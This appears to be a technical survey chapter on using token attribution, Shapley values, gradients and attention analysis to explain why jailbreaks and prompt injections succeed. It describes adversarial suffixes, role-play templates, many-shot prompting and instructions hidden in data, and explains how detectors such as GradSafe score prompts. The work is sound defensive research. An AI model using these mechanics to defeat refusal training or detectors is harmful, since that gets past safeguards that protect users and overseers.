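# Using attribution to diagnose why jailbreak prompts succeed

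## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and what attribution asks of them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the intended one. Both attacks consist only of text and leave the model's code and weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. A human reader often can't tell from the text why it works, and some of the most studied examples are gibberish.

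Attribution methods assign shares of something a model did to pieces of the input or to components inside the model. Researchers who apply these methods to attacks want to know which words made the attack succeed and how those words affected the model's refusal. Whether the answers help anyone build a better defence is less settled.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, a chat model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of internet text. This does not teach it to refuse requests, so developers add that later. In the pipeline that the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes, they first fine-tune the model on a small set of ideal replies. Then they collect human comparisons between replies, fit a reward model to those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce replies that score well.

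*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that refusal words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" consistently appear in the first few tokens of the safe example replies in training data, and that models tuned on such data struggle to refuse once a reply has begun. This is one reason so much of the research focuses on the first word of the reply.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent behind the prompt. The company's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of two scores for the reply itself, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A clearly unsafe reply now gets no reward however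 helpful it is, while a cautious partial answer can get a high one. This makes attribution harder, because the contrast between a stock refusal and a reply that begins with "Sure" is the easiest thing to explain, and a model that gives a harmless partial answer doesn't show that contrast.

### The attacks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak robustness, define a jailbreak formally. Start with a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker transforms it into a new prompt $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$, and the jailbreak succeeds if

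$$\text{Judge}\big(M(P_j),\, P_{\text{harm}}\big) = \text{true},$$

where the judge, often another model, decides whether the response fulfils the original intent. The judge compares the response with the original request and never reads the jailbreak prompt, since the transformation may have disguised the intent. For attribution the useful part is the pair of cases that comes with this definition: the same request, once refused and once answered.

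A prompt injection starts from a legitimate task, an instruction $s_t$ that the model should carry out on some data $x_t$. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, write the attack as an addition to the data: a separator $z$, followed by an injected prompt $p_e$. The model receives the joined string

$$s_t \,\|\, x_t \,\|\, z \,\|\, p_e$$

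and the attack succeeds if the response completes the attacker's task. Suppose a model summarises product reviews and one reviewer plants an instruction in a review. The summary then condemns the product because the reviewer ordered it to. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through a single channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades-old SQL injection attacks on databases.

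Authors use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, carried out by the system's own user, and uses "indirect prompt injection" for cases where a third party plants the text in a web page, email or document. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack taxonomies, also separates the two by whether the instructions arrive through external data. For diagnosis, an attack's goal matters more than its route. A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, but an injected instruction may ask for something harmless in itself, such as praise for a product. There may then be no refusal to overcome, and the question is whose instruction the model followed.

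Four forms of attack recur in this literature. The first is the adversarial suffix, a short, often unreadable string, found by automated search, that the attacker appends to a harmful request. Most of the suffixes in the studies below come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023. The second is the role-play template, readable text that assigns the model a persona or a fictional frame at odds with its safety training. In the third, the attacker fills the prompt with many examples of a model complying, so that the model continues the pattern. According to Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, success can rise with the number and quality of the examples, within the limits of the prompt length. The fourth is the indirect injection just described, an instruction hidden in data.

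### The parts of a prompt

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, divide an attacked prompt into pieces that also suit most other studies:

**harmful request + attack tokens + chat template tokens → reply**

The harmful request is what the attacker wants answered. The attack tokens are what the attacker adds to make the attack work. The chat template tokens are fixed formatting that the software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. Only the order of these three parts differs between forms of attack.

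| Attack form | Order of the parts |
|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | harmful request + attack tokens + chat template tokens |
| Role-play template | attack tokens + harmful request + attack tokens + chat template tokens |
| Many examples in context | attack tokens (the examples) + harmful request + chat template tokens |
| Instruction hidden in data | user's instruction + data + attack tokens + injected instruction + chat template tokens |

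In a prompt injection, the attack tokens are the separator, which can be empty, as it is in the simplest injection in Jia and colleagues' catalogue.

The chat template tokens are identical in every prompt, but they are the last thing the model processes before it replies. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found across several models that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in these tokens.

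Some attacks cannot be separated from the request, such as when an attacker translates the request into a rare language or encodes it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses a coarser division: system tokens (the developer's standing text at the start), instruction tokens (everything from the user) and post-instruction tokens (the chat template). The method can handle any jailbreak, but it does not mark in advance where the attack begins.

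### What happens inside the model

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position runs a residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Ben-Tov and colleagues, with normalisation and bias terms left out, layer $\ell$ updates the vector $X_j$ at position $j$ as follows:

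$$X_j^{(\ell)} = X_j^{(\ell-1)} + \text{MLP}\big(X_j^{(\ell-1)}\big) + \sum_{i \le j}\sum_{h} A_{j,i}^{(\ell,h)}\, X_i^{(\ell-1)}\, W_{VO}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. The double sum is the attention term. For each position $j$, attention head $h$ gives every position $i$ up to $j$ a weight $A$ between 0 and 1 and copies a version of the vector at $i$ into position $j$. The matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what the head copies. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

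Attention is the only term that moves information between positions, so attack tokens can influence the reply only through attention heads. It is also a sum, so we can split it exactly into a contribution from each source token through each head. Because heads don't read from later positions, the system tokens at the start have the same vectors whatever the user writes next, which is why Kumar and Ahuja can ignore those tokens.

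### The three choices in an attribution

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe attribution as a function that takes one output of a model and assigns a score to each input feature, training example or internal component. They argue that the methods for all three share a few techniques, mainly perturbing something and measuring the change, or computing a gradient. Researchers studying jailbreaks mostly score input tokens and internal components. Their answers about the same jailbreak differ depending on what they choose to explain, what they score, and what they compare the attacked prompt with.

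Researchers often choose the first word of the reply as the thing to explain. Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, begins most of its refusals with the token "I". *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building dialogue agents, reports that the model's openings vary widely on harmless requests, where the most likely one, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. The probability of "I" can therefore stand in for refusal. Kumar and Ahuja instead measure how far the whole distribution over first tokens is from the distribution in the refused case. Both measures avoid generating a full reply for every test, but they can mislead because a model may open with "Sure" and then decline. Ben-Tov and colleagues keep a separate category for these failed attacks. Other researchers explain a signal inside the model, such as the strength of the refusal direction, a direction in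 the activations (the model's internal vectors) that tracks refusal and partly causes it. When the model is an agent under injection, the natural thing to explain is an action, such as a tool call that sends an email.

Attribution can assign credit to tokens, attention heads, or features, which are directions in the residual stream that researchers can interpret as concepts. Kumar and Ahuja take their features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of such directions. Token attribution identifies text the attacker wrote, which a filter could act on. Researchers can learn more about the mechanism by attributing to heads or features, but someone then has to work out what each one does.

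The comparison case gets the least attention, but it can change the answer completely. Comparing an attacked prompt with the bare harmful request attributes compliance to the suffix, while comparing it with a harmless request that has the same suffix attributes any difference to the harmful words. Deletion methods compare the prompt with a copy that lacks some tokens, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a chosen baseline input. Kumar and Ahuja use the original request that the model refused, which is probably the most natural choice for a jailbreak. The two prompts differ in length, so the researchers repeat or skip the original's instruction tokens until the lengths match. They call this scheme arbitrary but report that other schemes gave similar results.

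### Sensitivity, cause and origin

People who ask why a jailbreak worked may be asking any of three questions, and a method that answers one can seem to answer all three.

Someone diagnosing a jailbreak may want to know which tokens the output is sensitive to. A saliency score measures this, commonly with a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a token's vector moved a little. But part of a prompt can cause the output and still score low. In an invented example, the probability of refusal is $\sigma(4 - 10a)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $a$ runs from 0 (no suffix) to 1 (full suffix). This model refuses 98% of the time without the suffix and about 0.25% of the time with it, so the suffix causes the compliance. Yet at $a = 1$ the curve's slope is about a hundredth of its steepest value, so a gradient taken there would give the suffix a score close to zero.

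A researcher who wants to know which tokens cause compliance has to intervene on the model. Attention knockout blocks attention from one group of tokens to another; if the jailbreak then fails, it needed that path. Activation patching copies activations from a successful attack into a failed one; if the failed attack then succeeds, those activations were enough. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it describes what drove the output, and researchers usually check this with interventions like these. Causal explanations also differ in scope. Kumar and Ahuja distinguish global explanations, which cover jailbreaks in general (for example, that they succeed by making a request look less harmful to the model), from local ones, which cover one prompt. They prefer local explanations because different attack strategies may work through different internal concepts.

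Or they may want to know why training produced a model in which these tokens have this effect. Scoring tokens in a finished model cannot answer that. Two candidate explanations are the early position of refusals in the training data and the reliance on the template region that Leong and colleagues found. A convincing test would change the suspected cause and check whether the weakness goes away. Leong and colleagues took a step in this direction by detaching the safety mechanism from the template region, and they reported promising results against jailbreaks.

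### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. For a detector, the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

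Suppose a detector gives four attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign prompts the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of an attack and a benign prompt, so the AUROC is 0.85. If the detector blocks everything above 0.5, it misses one attack in four (a false negative rate of 25%) and flags one benign prompt in five (a false positive rate of 20%). If three of the attacks, including the missed one, would have worked on the undefended model, the detector reduces the attack success rate from 75% to 25%.

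Moving the threshold to 0.95 makes the detector miss every attack but leaves its AUROC at 0.85. Jia and colleagues object to AUROC as the sole measure because it describes a ranking, while a deployed detector needs a threshold set in advance. They found detectors with high AUROCs that still produced many false positives, false negatives or both. Even a false positive rate of 1% means a hundred false alarms in every ten thousand benign prompts.

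Attack success rate also depends on the judge and the number of attempts. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a judge that grades replies from 0 to 1. They count scores of 0.65 and above as successes, 0.35 and below as failures, and the rest as borderline, so other cut-offs would give other rates. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that figure. It therefore need not conflict with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found that injection success rates declined over 2025. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare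 unlike things. Xu and colleagues add that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses. Attribution could in principle tell such attacks apart.

### Why the methods need the weights

Anyone can delete words from a prompt and watch how the reply changes, even through a public chat window. This takes only black-box access, which covers a model's inputs and outputs. Gradients, attention weights and activations require what security researchers call white-box access, the ability to run the model and look inside it. Outside researchers therefore study open-weight models, which anyone can download, and mostly small ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues did their main analysis on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and checked the critical results on two others, the larger with 8 billion. The largest model in Kumar and Ahuja's experiments has 27 billion.

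A developer has white-box access to its own models and could run the same analyses on them. Outsiders cannot do this with closed commercial models. NIST notes that suffixes found on open-weight models can transfer to closed ones, so open models are a reasonable place to look for attacks. But a suffix's success on a closed model is weak evidence that it works there by the same mechanism.

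## Scoring tokens by deleting them or by taking gradients

The simplest way to find out which words made a jailbreak work is to delete some and run the prompt again. Gradient methods need far less compute, which is why most token-level work on jailbreaks uses them. Both methods score each token, but their scores for the same prompt can differ widely.

### Deletion and Shapley values

Let $f(S)$ be the model's compliance when the prompt contains only the set of tokens $S$. Compliance could mean the share of replies that a judge marks as harmful, or the probability of an agreeable first word. If $N$ is the full set of $n$ tokens, leave-one-out deletion (also called occlusion) scores token $i$ by the drop in compliance when that token alone goes missing:

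$$D_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes $n+1$ model runs, one for the full prompt and one for each token.

Deleting parts of a prompt one at a time understates their effect when the attack is redundant. In an invented example, a jailbreak contains two phrases, either of which is enough by itself. Compliance is 0.90 with both phrases, 0.88 with only one and 0.05 with neither. Deleting either phrase lowers compliance from 0.90 to 0.88, so each scores 0.02. Someone reading those scores would conclude that neither phrase matters, although together they raise compliance by 0.85.

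Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this. Add the tokens to an empty prompt one at a time in a random order, and record how much compliance changes when token $i$ goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Two phrases can be added in only two orders. The phrase added first raises compliance by 0.83 and the one added second raises it by 0.02, so each phrase's score is the average, $(0.83+0.02)/2 = 0.425$. The two scores sum to 0.85, the whole effect of the attack, and this summing to the whole effect is called completeness.

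Exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of the $n$ tokens, which takes $2^n$ runs, or over a million for a 20-token suffix. In practice, people sample random orders in which to delete the tokens (a hundred orders of 20 tokens take about 1,900 runs) or score whole phrases instead of single tokens.

Deletion scores can be more useful than Shapley values, even when compute is not a constraint. Suppose the attack needs both phrases, so that compliance is 0.90 with both and 0.05 otherwise. Deletion now gives each phrase 0.85, while Shapley still gives each 0.425. A defender who plans to strip out one phrase needs to tell this attack from the previous one, because stripping the phrase stops this attack but does almost nothing to the other. Deletion scores show that difference, although a score of 0.02 does not prove that a phrase did nothing.

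The remedy is to delete tokens in groups as well. Removing both phrases in the first example produces the full drop of 0.85. Twenty tokens form 190 pairs, which is few enough to test, but hand-written role-play templates often repeat the same demand many times, and then deleting pairs isn't enough.

A similar problem occurs inside models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, to features from a sparse autoencoder. When the experimenters inserted sentiment words, SHAP scores identified the responsible features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted such words, the AUROC fell to 0.520 and 0.509, close to chance, even though a readout of the model registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. This is probably because a deletion shifts many features, each by too little to detect.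 So if a jailbreak still works after a researcher switches off one feature, that feature may still have been part of the cause.

### Gradients

The embedding $x_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ at the model's input, and $F(x)$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a chosen reply. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient of $F$ with respect to every token's embedding, however long the prompt.

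The gradient norm, $\|\nabla_{x_i} F\|_2$, measures how strongly the output $F$ responds to a small change in the token's embedding, in the direction that changes $F$ most. It has no sign, so a token that pushes the model towards refusal can score as high as one that pushes it towards compliance. Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F$, takes the same amount of compute and keeps the sign. It is a first-order estimate of how much $F$ would fall if the token's embedding were reduced to zero, so it approximates deletion with little compute.

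Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input $x^0$, often all zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real prompt:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x^0_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral in steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Huang and Chan (2026) used 16 steps in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Integrated gradients scores, like Shapley values, add up to $F(x) - F(x^0)$, a property called completeness. Gradient Shapley, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparison, also combines gradients from several points between a baseline and the prompt. It approximates Shapley values without the huge number of runs needed to compute them exactly.

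The two-phrase example shows how these scores relate. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (phrase absent) to 1 (phrase present), and let compliance vary smoothly between the four known values:

$$f(a,b) = 0.05 + 0.83a + 0.83b - 0.81ab$$

At the full prompt, where $a = b = 1$, the slope in $a$ is $0.83 - 0.81 = 0.02$. Both simple gradient scores therefore repeat deletion's answer. Integrated gradients averages the slope $0.83 - 0.81\alpha$ over the path and arrives at 0.425, the Shapley value. (The match is exact only because the formula is so simple.)

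| Method | Cost for $n$ tokens | Score per phrase when either is enough | Score per phrase when both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $n+1$ runs | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value | $2^n$ runs | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Gradient norm | one forward and one backward pass | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | one forward and one backward pass | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | one forward and one backward pass per step | 0.425 | 0.425 |

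A gradient describes the model only near one prompt, so a suffix that causes compliance can still score close to zero, as in the earlier example. This kind of saturation harms the ranking of tokens within a single prompt less than it seems to, because it tends to shrink all the scores together. Redundancy is worse for the ranking because it lowers the scores of only the redundant tokens, so in the example a stray comma worth 0.03 would rank above both halves of the attack.

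### Token Highlighter and GradSafe

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, applied the gradient norm directly to jailbreaks. Their method never generates a reply in order to score the tokens. It takes a fixed agreeable opening $y$, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and computes how likely the model would be to begin that way. Each token in the user's query then gets the score

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \|\nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x)\|_2$$

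Token Highlighter multiplies the embeddings of the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens by a number below 1 (0.3 for one model, 0.5 for the other), then has the model answer the altered query. GCG builds its suffixes by following the gradient of much the same quantity as Token Highlighter uses for its scores, so Token Highlighter in effect runs the attacker's search in reverse. As one would expect, every highlighted token in the three GCG prompts that Hu and colleagues display lies inside the suffix.

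The best evidence that the ranking is meaningful comes from a control in which the software shrinks randomly chosen tokens instead. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the attack success rate averaged over six attacks was 0.730 without a defence, 0.550 with random tokens shrunk and 0.142 with the highlighted tokens shrunk. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 0.115, 0.030 and 0.018. Weakening almost any quarter of the prompt stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on that model, so using the ranking could lower the rate only slightly further.

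A highlighted token isn't necessarily malicious, because the method always picks a quarter of the query. In harmless questions, it picked punctuation and words such as "How" and "Please". A high probability of "Sure" also doesn't mean that the model would do harm, since a model opens agreeably when someone asks for a recipe. Hu and colleagues tried three agreeable openings on Vicuna, with success rates of 0.142, 0.143 and 0.145. The choice of wording made little difference, but because all three openings were agreeable, the comparison doesn't show whether an agreeable opening is a good proxy for harmful compliance. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) adapts the score to search retrieved documents for planted answers, and IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* uses it to examine prompts.

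*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector, built on Llama 2, that also starts from the reply "Sure" but takes the gradient with respect to the model's weights instead of the input tokens. This gradient describes how training would have to change the weights to make "Sure" a more likely reply to the prompt. Xie, Fang and colleagues expect these changes to look alike across unsafe prompts, because training would have to undo the same safety behaviour each time.

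To find the weights where this holds, the researchers used just two unsafe and two safe prompts. They split the gradient into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or a column of a weight matrix, and used the average over the unsafe prompts as a reference. They kept the slices in which the gradients of unsafe prompts were much more similar to the reference than those of safe prompts. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference over those slices, and the detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

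Xie and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, GradSafe scored 0.936, while random guessing would score about 0.44, the share of prompts that are unsafe. When they replaced "Sure" with "I'm sorry", GradSafe still scored 0.914. With the single word "I", which they regard as neutral, the score dropped to 0.687, and on a version of Llama 2 without safety training it was 0.574.

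These variations are more informative about the method than the headline figure. If a refusal works nearly as well as "Sure", the score can't be measuring willingness to comply. It seems to reflect whether a prompt engages the weights that safety training shaped, which is consistent with the poor result on the untrained model. GradSafe also produces one number for the whole prompt, so it can't identify the attack tokens. XSTest consists mostly of short, plain requests, and the researchers use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so the evaluation tests something closer to recognising harmful requests than to diagnosing how an attack made the model comply with one.

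### Saliency on a defender's instruction

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, used saliency to explain a detector they had already built. The detector, which uses no attribution, adds a short encouraging instruction before the user's prompt, such as a sentence telling the model it is a good assistant. It then softens the model's output probabilities with a temperature setting, checks how confident the model is in the first word of its reply, and treats low confidence as a sign of a jailbreak. The paper covers the saliency analysis in a few sentences and a figure, and describes the method in an appendix.

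The researchers measured how much of the saliency fell on their own instruction, which is a different thing from how much fell on the attack tokens. With $m$ tokens in the instruction, $q$ tokens in the user's prompt, and $s_{j,t}$ for the saliency of input token $j$ when the model produces output token $t$, the contribution over the first $k$ output tokens is

$$\text{PC}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_{i,t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m+q} s_{j,t}} \sqrt{\frac{m+q}{m}}$$

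On Vicuna-7B, the instruction contributed more to the first word of the reply for benign prompts than for jailbreaks. The difference was weaker over the first five and first ten words. This limits what the finding can explain, because the harmful content of a reply comes later.

The square root is meant to correct for prompt length, but it does so only partly. If saliency were spread evenly over all the tokens, the formula would give $\sqrt{m/(m+q)}$, which still falls as the prompt gets longer. A six-token instruction would then score 0.41 in front of a 30-token question and 0.14 in front of a 300-token role-play template, even if the model treated it the same way in both cases. Unless the jailbreaks and the benign prompts had similar lengths, some of the reported gap is probably due to length.

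Chen and colleagues also conclude that jailbreak suffixes hijack most of the model's attention. Their measure can't establish that, since saliency that moves away from the instruction could just as well move to the harmful request. Their ablation is better evidence that the instruction matters. Adding the instruction raised the detector's AUROC on Vicuna-7B from 0.16 to 0.79 against readable jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated search method. The 0.16 is also hard to reconcile with their idea that jailbreaks leave a model confused and less confident. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that, without the instruction, Vicuna was usually more confident on these jailbreaks than on benign prompts.

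### When the first word looks normal

Prompt injections can also hide in images. The attacker alters the pixels slightly so that a model that reads both images and text follows the attacker's instruction. Since such a model turns the image into a sequence of embeddings, the same scoring methods apply. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) first used a form of deletion, sliding a window of zeros along the image embeddings. These attacks still worked with the window at most positions, but their success rate fell sharply at a few narrow intervals, each of which the attack depended on.

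Deletion is too slow for a defence that must run on every image, so the researchers turned to gradients. Taking the gradient of the attacker's whole target reply requires a lot of computation, and a defender doesn't know the target in advance. The obvious shortcut is to take the gradient of the first generated word alone.

They argue that this shortcut fails when the attacker's target reply begins with the word the model would have produced anyway. If the model would start with "I" on the clean image and the target also starts with "I", the gradient of that word explains why the model says "I", which the attack did not cause. Their theorem shows that, for a perturbation of size $\epsilon$, the first-word gradient on the attacked image equals the one on the clean image plus a term of order $\epsilon$. The tokens that make the *rest* of the reply go wrong may therefore not stand out.

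Their substitute ignores which word comes out. Let $h_1$ be the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the first word. The score of image token $e_j$ is the sensitivity of that vector's length:

$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$$

A second theorem is that this score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the full target reply. The proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that the attacker's later words depend on the image mainly through $h_1$. This can hold only loosely, because later positions in a transformer use the vectors of earlier positions from lower layers and never use the last layer's output. Another is that the gradient driving those later words points along $h_1$ itself, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

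The experiments give the score more modest support. Zhang and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens and measured how many attacks still worked. When the attack changed the reply's first word, masking by either score left 0.91% of attacks working. When it kept the first word, 30.91% survived masking by the first-word gradient and 24.55% survived masking by the new score. The researchers also tried two published jailbreaks that steer the opening of the reply. Masking by the new score instead of the first-word gradient lowered the share that survived from 13.08% to 7.88% for one and from 31.54% to 20.19% for the other. Without masking, the two attacks succeeded 71.54% and 97.69% of the time, so even the first-word gradient, which supposedly misses such attacks, found many of the right tokens.

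### Testing the scores

Researchers usually check whether an attribution is faithful by removing the highest-scoring tokens and seeing whether the output changes more than when they remove other tokens. This check shares a weakness with scoring tokens by deletion, because a prompt with missing tokens is unlike the text the model trained on. If the model refuses after someone deletes a token, the token may have carried the attack, or the prompt may have stopped making sense without it. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since an embedding halfway between zero and a real token usually doesn't correspond to any token.

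Huang and Chan use a gentler test, in which a token's score sets the probability that its embedding is kept. They also found that an earlier version of this test gave better results to methods that kept more text. On film reviews, random scores beat plain gradients 0.132 to 0.087 because the random scores left an average of 80 words in place, while the gradients left 21.

They then made every method keep the same expected number of words and ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets of sentiment, question answering and open-ended writing. When the test *kept* the words with high scores, plain gradients did better than random scores on both models (0.500 vs. 0.427 on one and 0.467 vs. 0.365 on the other). When it *removed* those words, gradients did better on one model and slightly worse than random scores on the other (0.490 vs. 0.499). Most of the advantage over random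 scores appeared only when more than half of the words were kept. The researchers can't tell whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order or the tasks need more context.

None of these tasks involves an attack. Jailbreaks could be easier, since Token Highlighter beat its random control by a wide margin on Vicuna. They could also be harder, since in *DMDIntel* (2026), a masking test on hate speech, integrated gradients did well at finding explicit toxic words but tended to miss words that mattered because of context. A method with this weakness would probably score the alarming words in a harmful request highly and overlook the innocuous framing that made the model comply.

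Attribution methods also have mathematical limits that tuning can't remove. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves when its input changes. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The two-phrase example illustrates the problem, since a score of 0.425 fits both an attack that still works after a phrase is deleted and one that doesn't.

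The theorem shows that these methods *can* fail, given a rich enough class of models. It doesn't show that they fail on the models people actually train, and it doesn't apply to direct experiments. To test whether an attack works without a certain phrase, we can run the model on the prompt with that phrase removed, though the resulting prompt may be unnatural.

Nguyen's reply to such problems is that a score means nothing until the researcher has specified what it explains, what stays constant and which tokens may receive credit. In an experiment with integrated gradients on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words, which it reads along with the prompt, received 29% of the attribution and the user's question received 25%. These scores correctly describe what helped the model predict the next word. But the earlier words themselves came from the question, so the scores don't show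 that the question hardly mattered.

Scoring the tokens behind a harmful sentence halfway through a reply can hide the role of a jailbreak suffix. Most of the credit may go to earlier sentences in the reply, even though the suffix may have caused all of them. In deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) found that counting the influence that passes through generated text improved faithfulness by 11% on average over scoring the prompt directly. Integrated gradients should satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the difference in the model's output between the baseline and the prompt. Nguyen found that this fails on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, because the choice of subnetworks changes abruptly along the path from the baseline to the prompt.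 Holding the choice fixed removed much of the error.

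## Attention and the flow of information from attack tokens

Deletion and gradient scores estimate how much an attack token affects the reply, but they don't show how the effect travels through the attention heads, which are its only route. Software can record the heads' attention weights during an ordinary run and draw them as a coloured map over the prompt. This map can mislead, because a head can give a token a large weight and still copy almost nothing from it.

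### Weights and contributions

In the residual stream formula given earlier, an attention head adds a contribution $A_{j,i}\, X_i W_{VO}$ from each token $i$ to position $j$. This is the attention weight $A_{j,i}$ multiplied by the value vector $X_i W_{VO}$, which holds what the head would copy from the token. A head's weights over all the tokens sum to 1. Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.8 and a word a weight of 0.2, but the full stop's value vector has length 0.1 and the word's has length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4. An attention map would make the full stop look four times as important as the word, although the word contributes five times as much.

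Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, an early language model. On 992 text sequences from Wikipedia, the separator tokens that mark the end of each paragraph received very large weights but contributed little, because their value vectors tended to be short wherever their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and value vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. A likely reason is that a head's weights have to sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to copy, and weight placed on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output.

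Chat models often leave surplus attention on the first token of the prompt. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open-weight models, the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an average one in the same head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested the vector directly by setting it to zero in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention, and found that it carried no useful information there. So when an attack draws a head's attention away from a harmful request, the consequences depend on what the head copies instead, which the attention weights alone don't show.

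### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating attention maps before anyone used them on jailbreaks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained classifiers with a single attention layer on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of attention was about 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with deletion scores. On one set of newsgroup posts, both correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. For one negative review, the trained model attended mainly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace constructed weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced essentially the same prediction.

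Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second argument. Jain and Wallace had inserted their alternative weights by hand, separately for each review, whereas a model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, and a classifier reduces each review to one number, so many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could still provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

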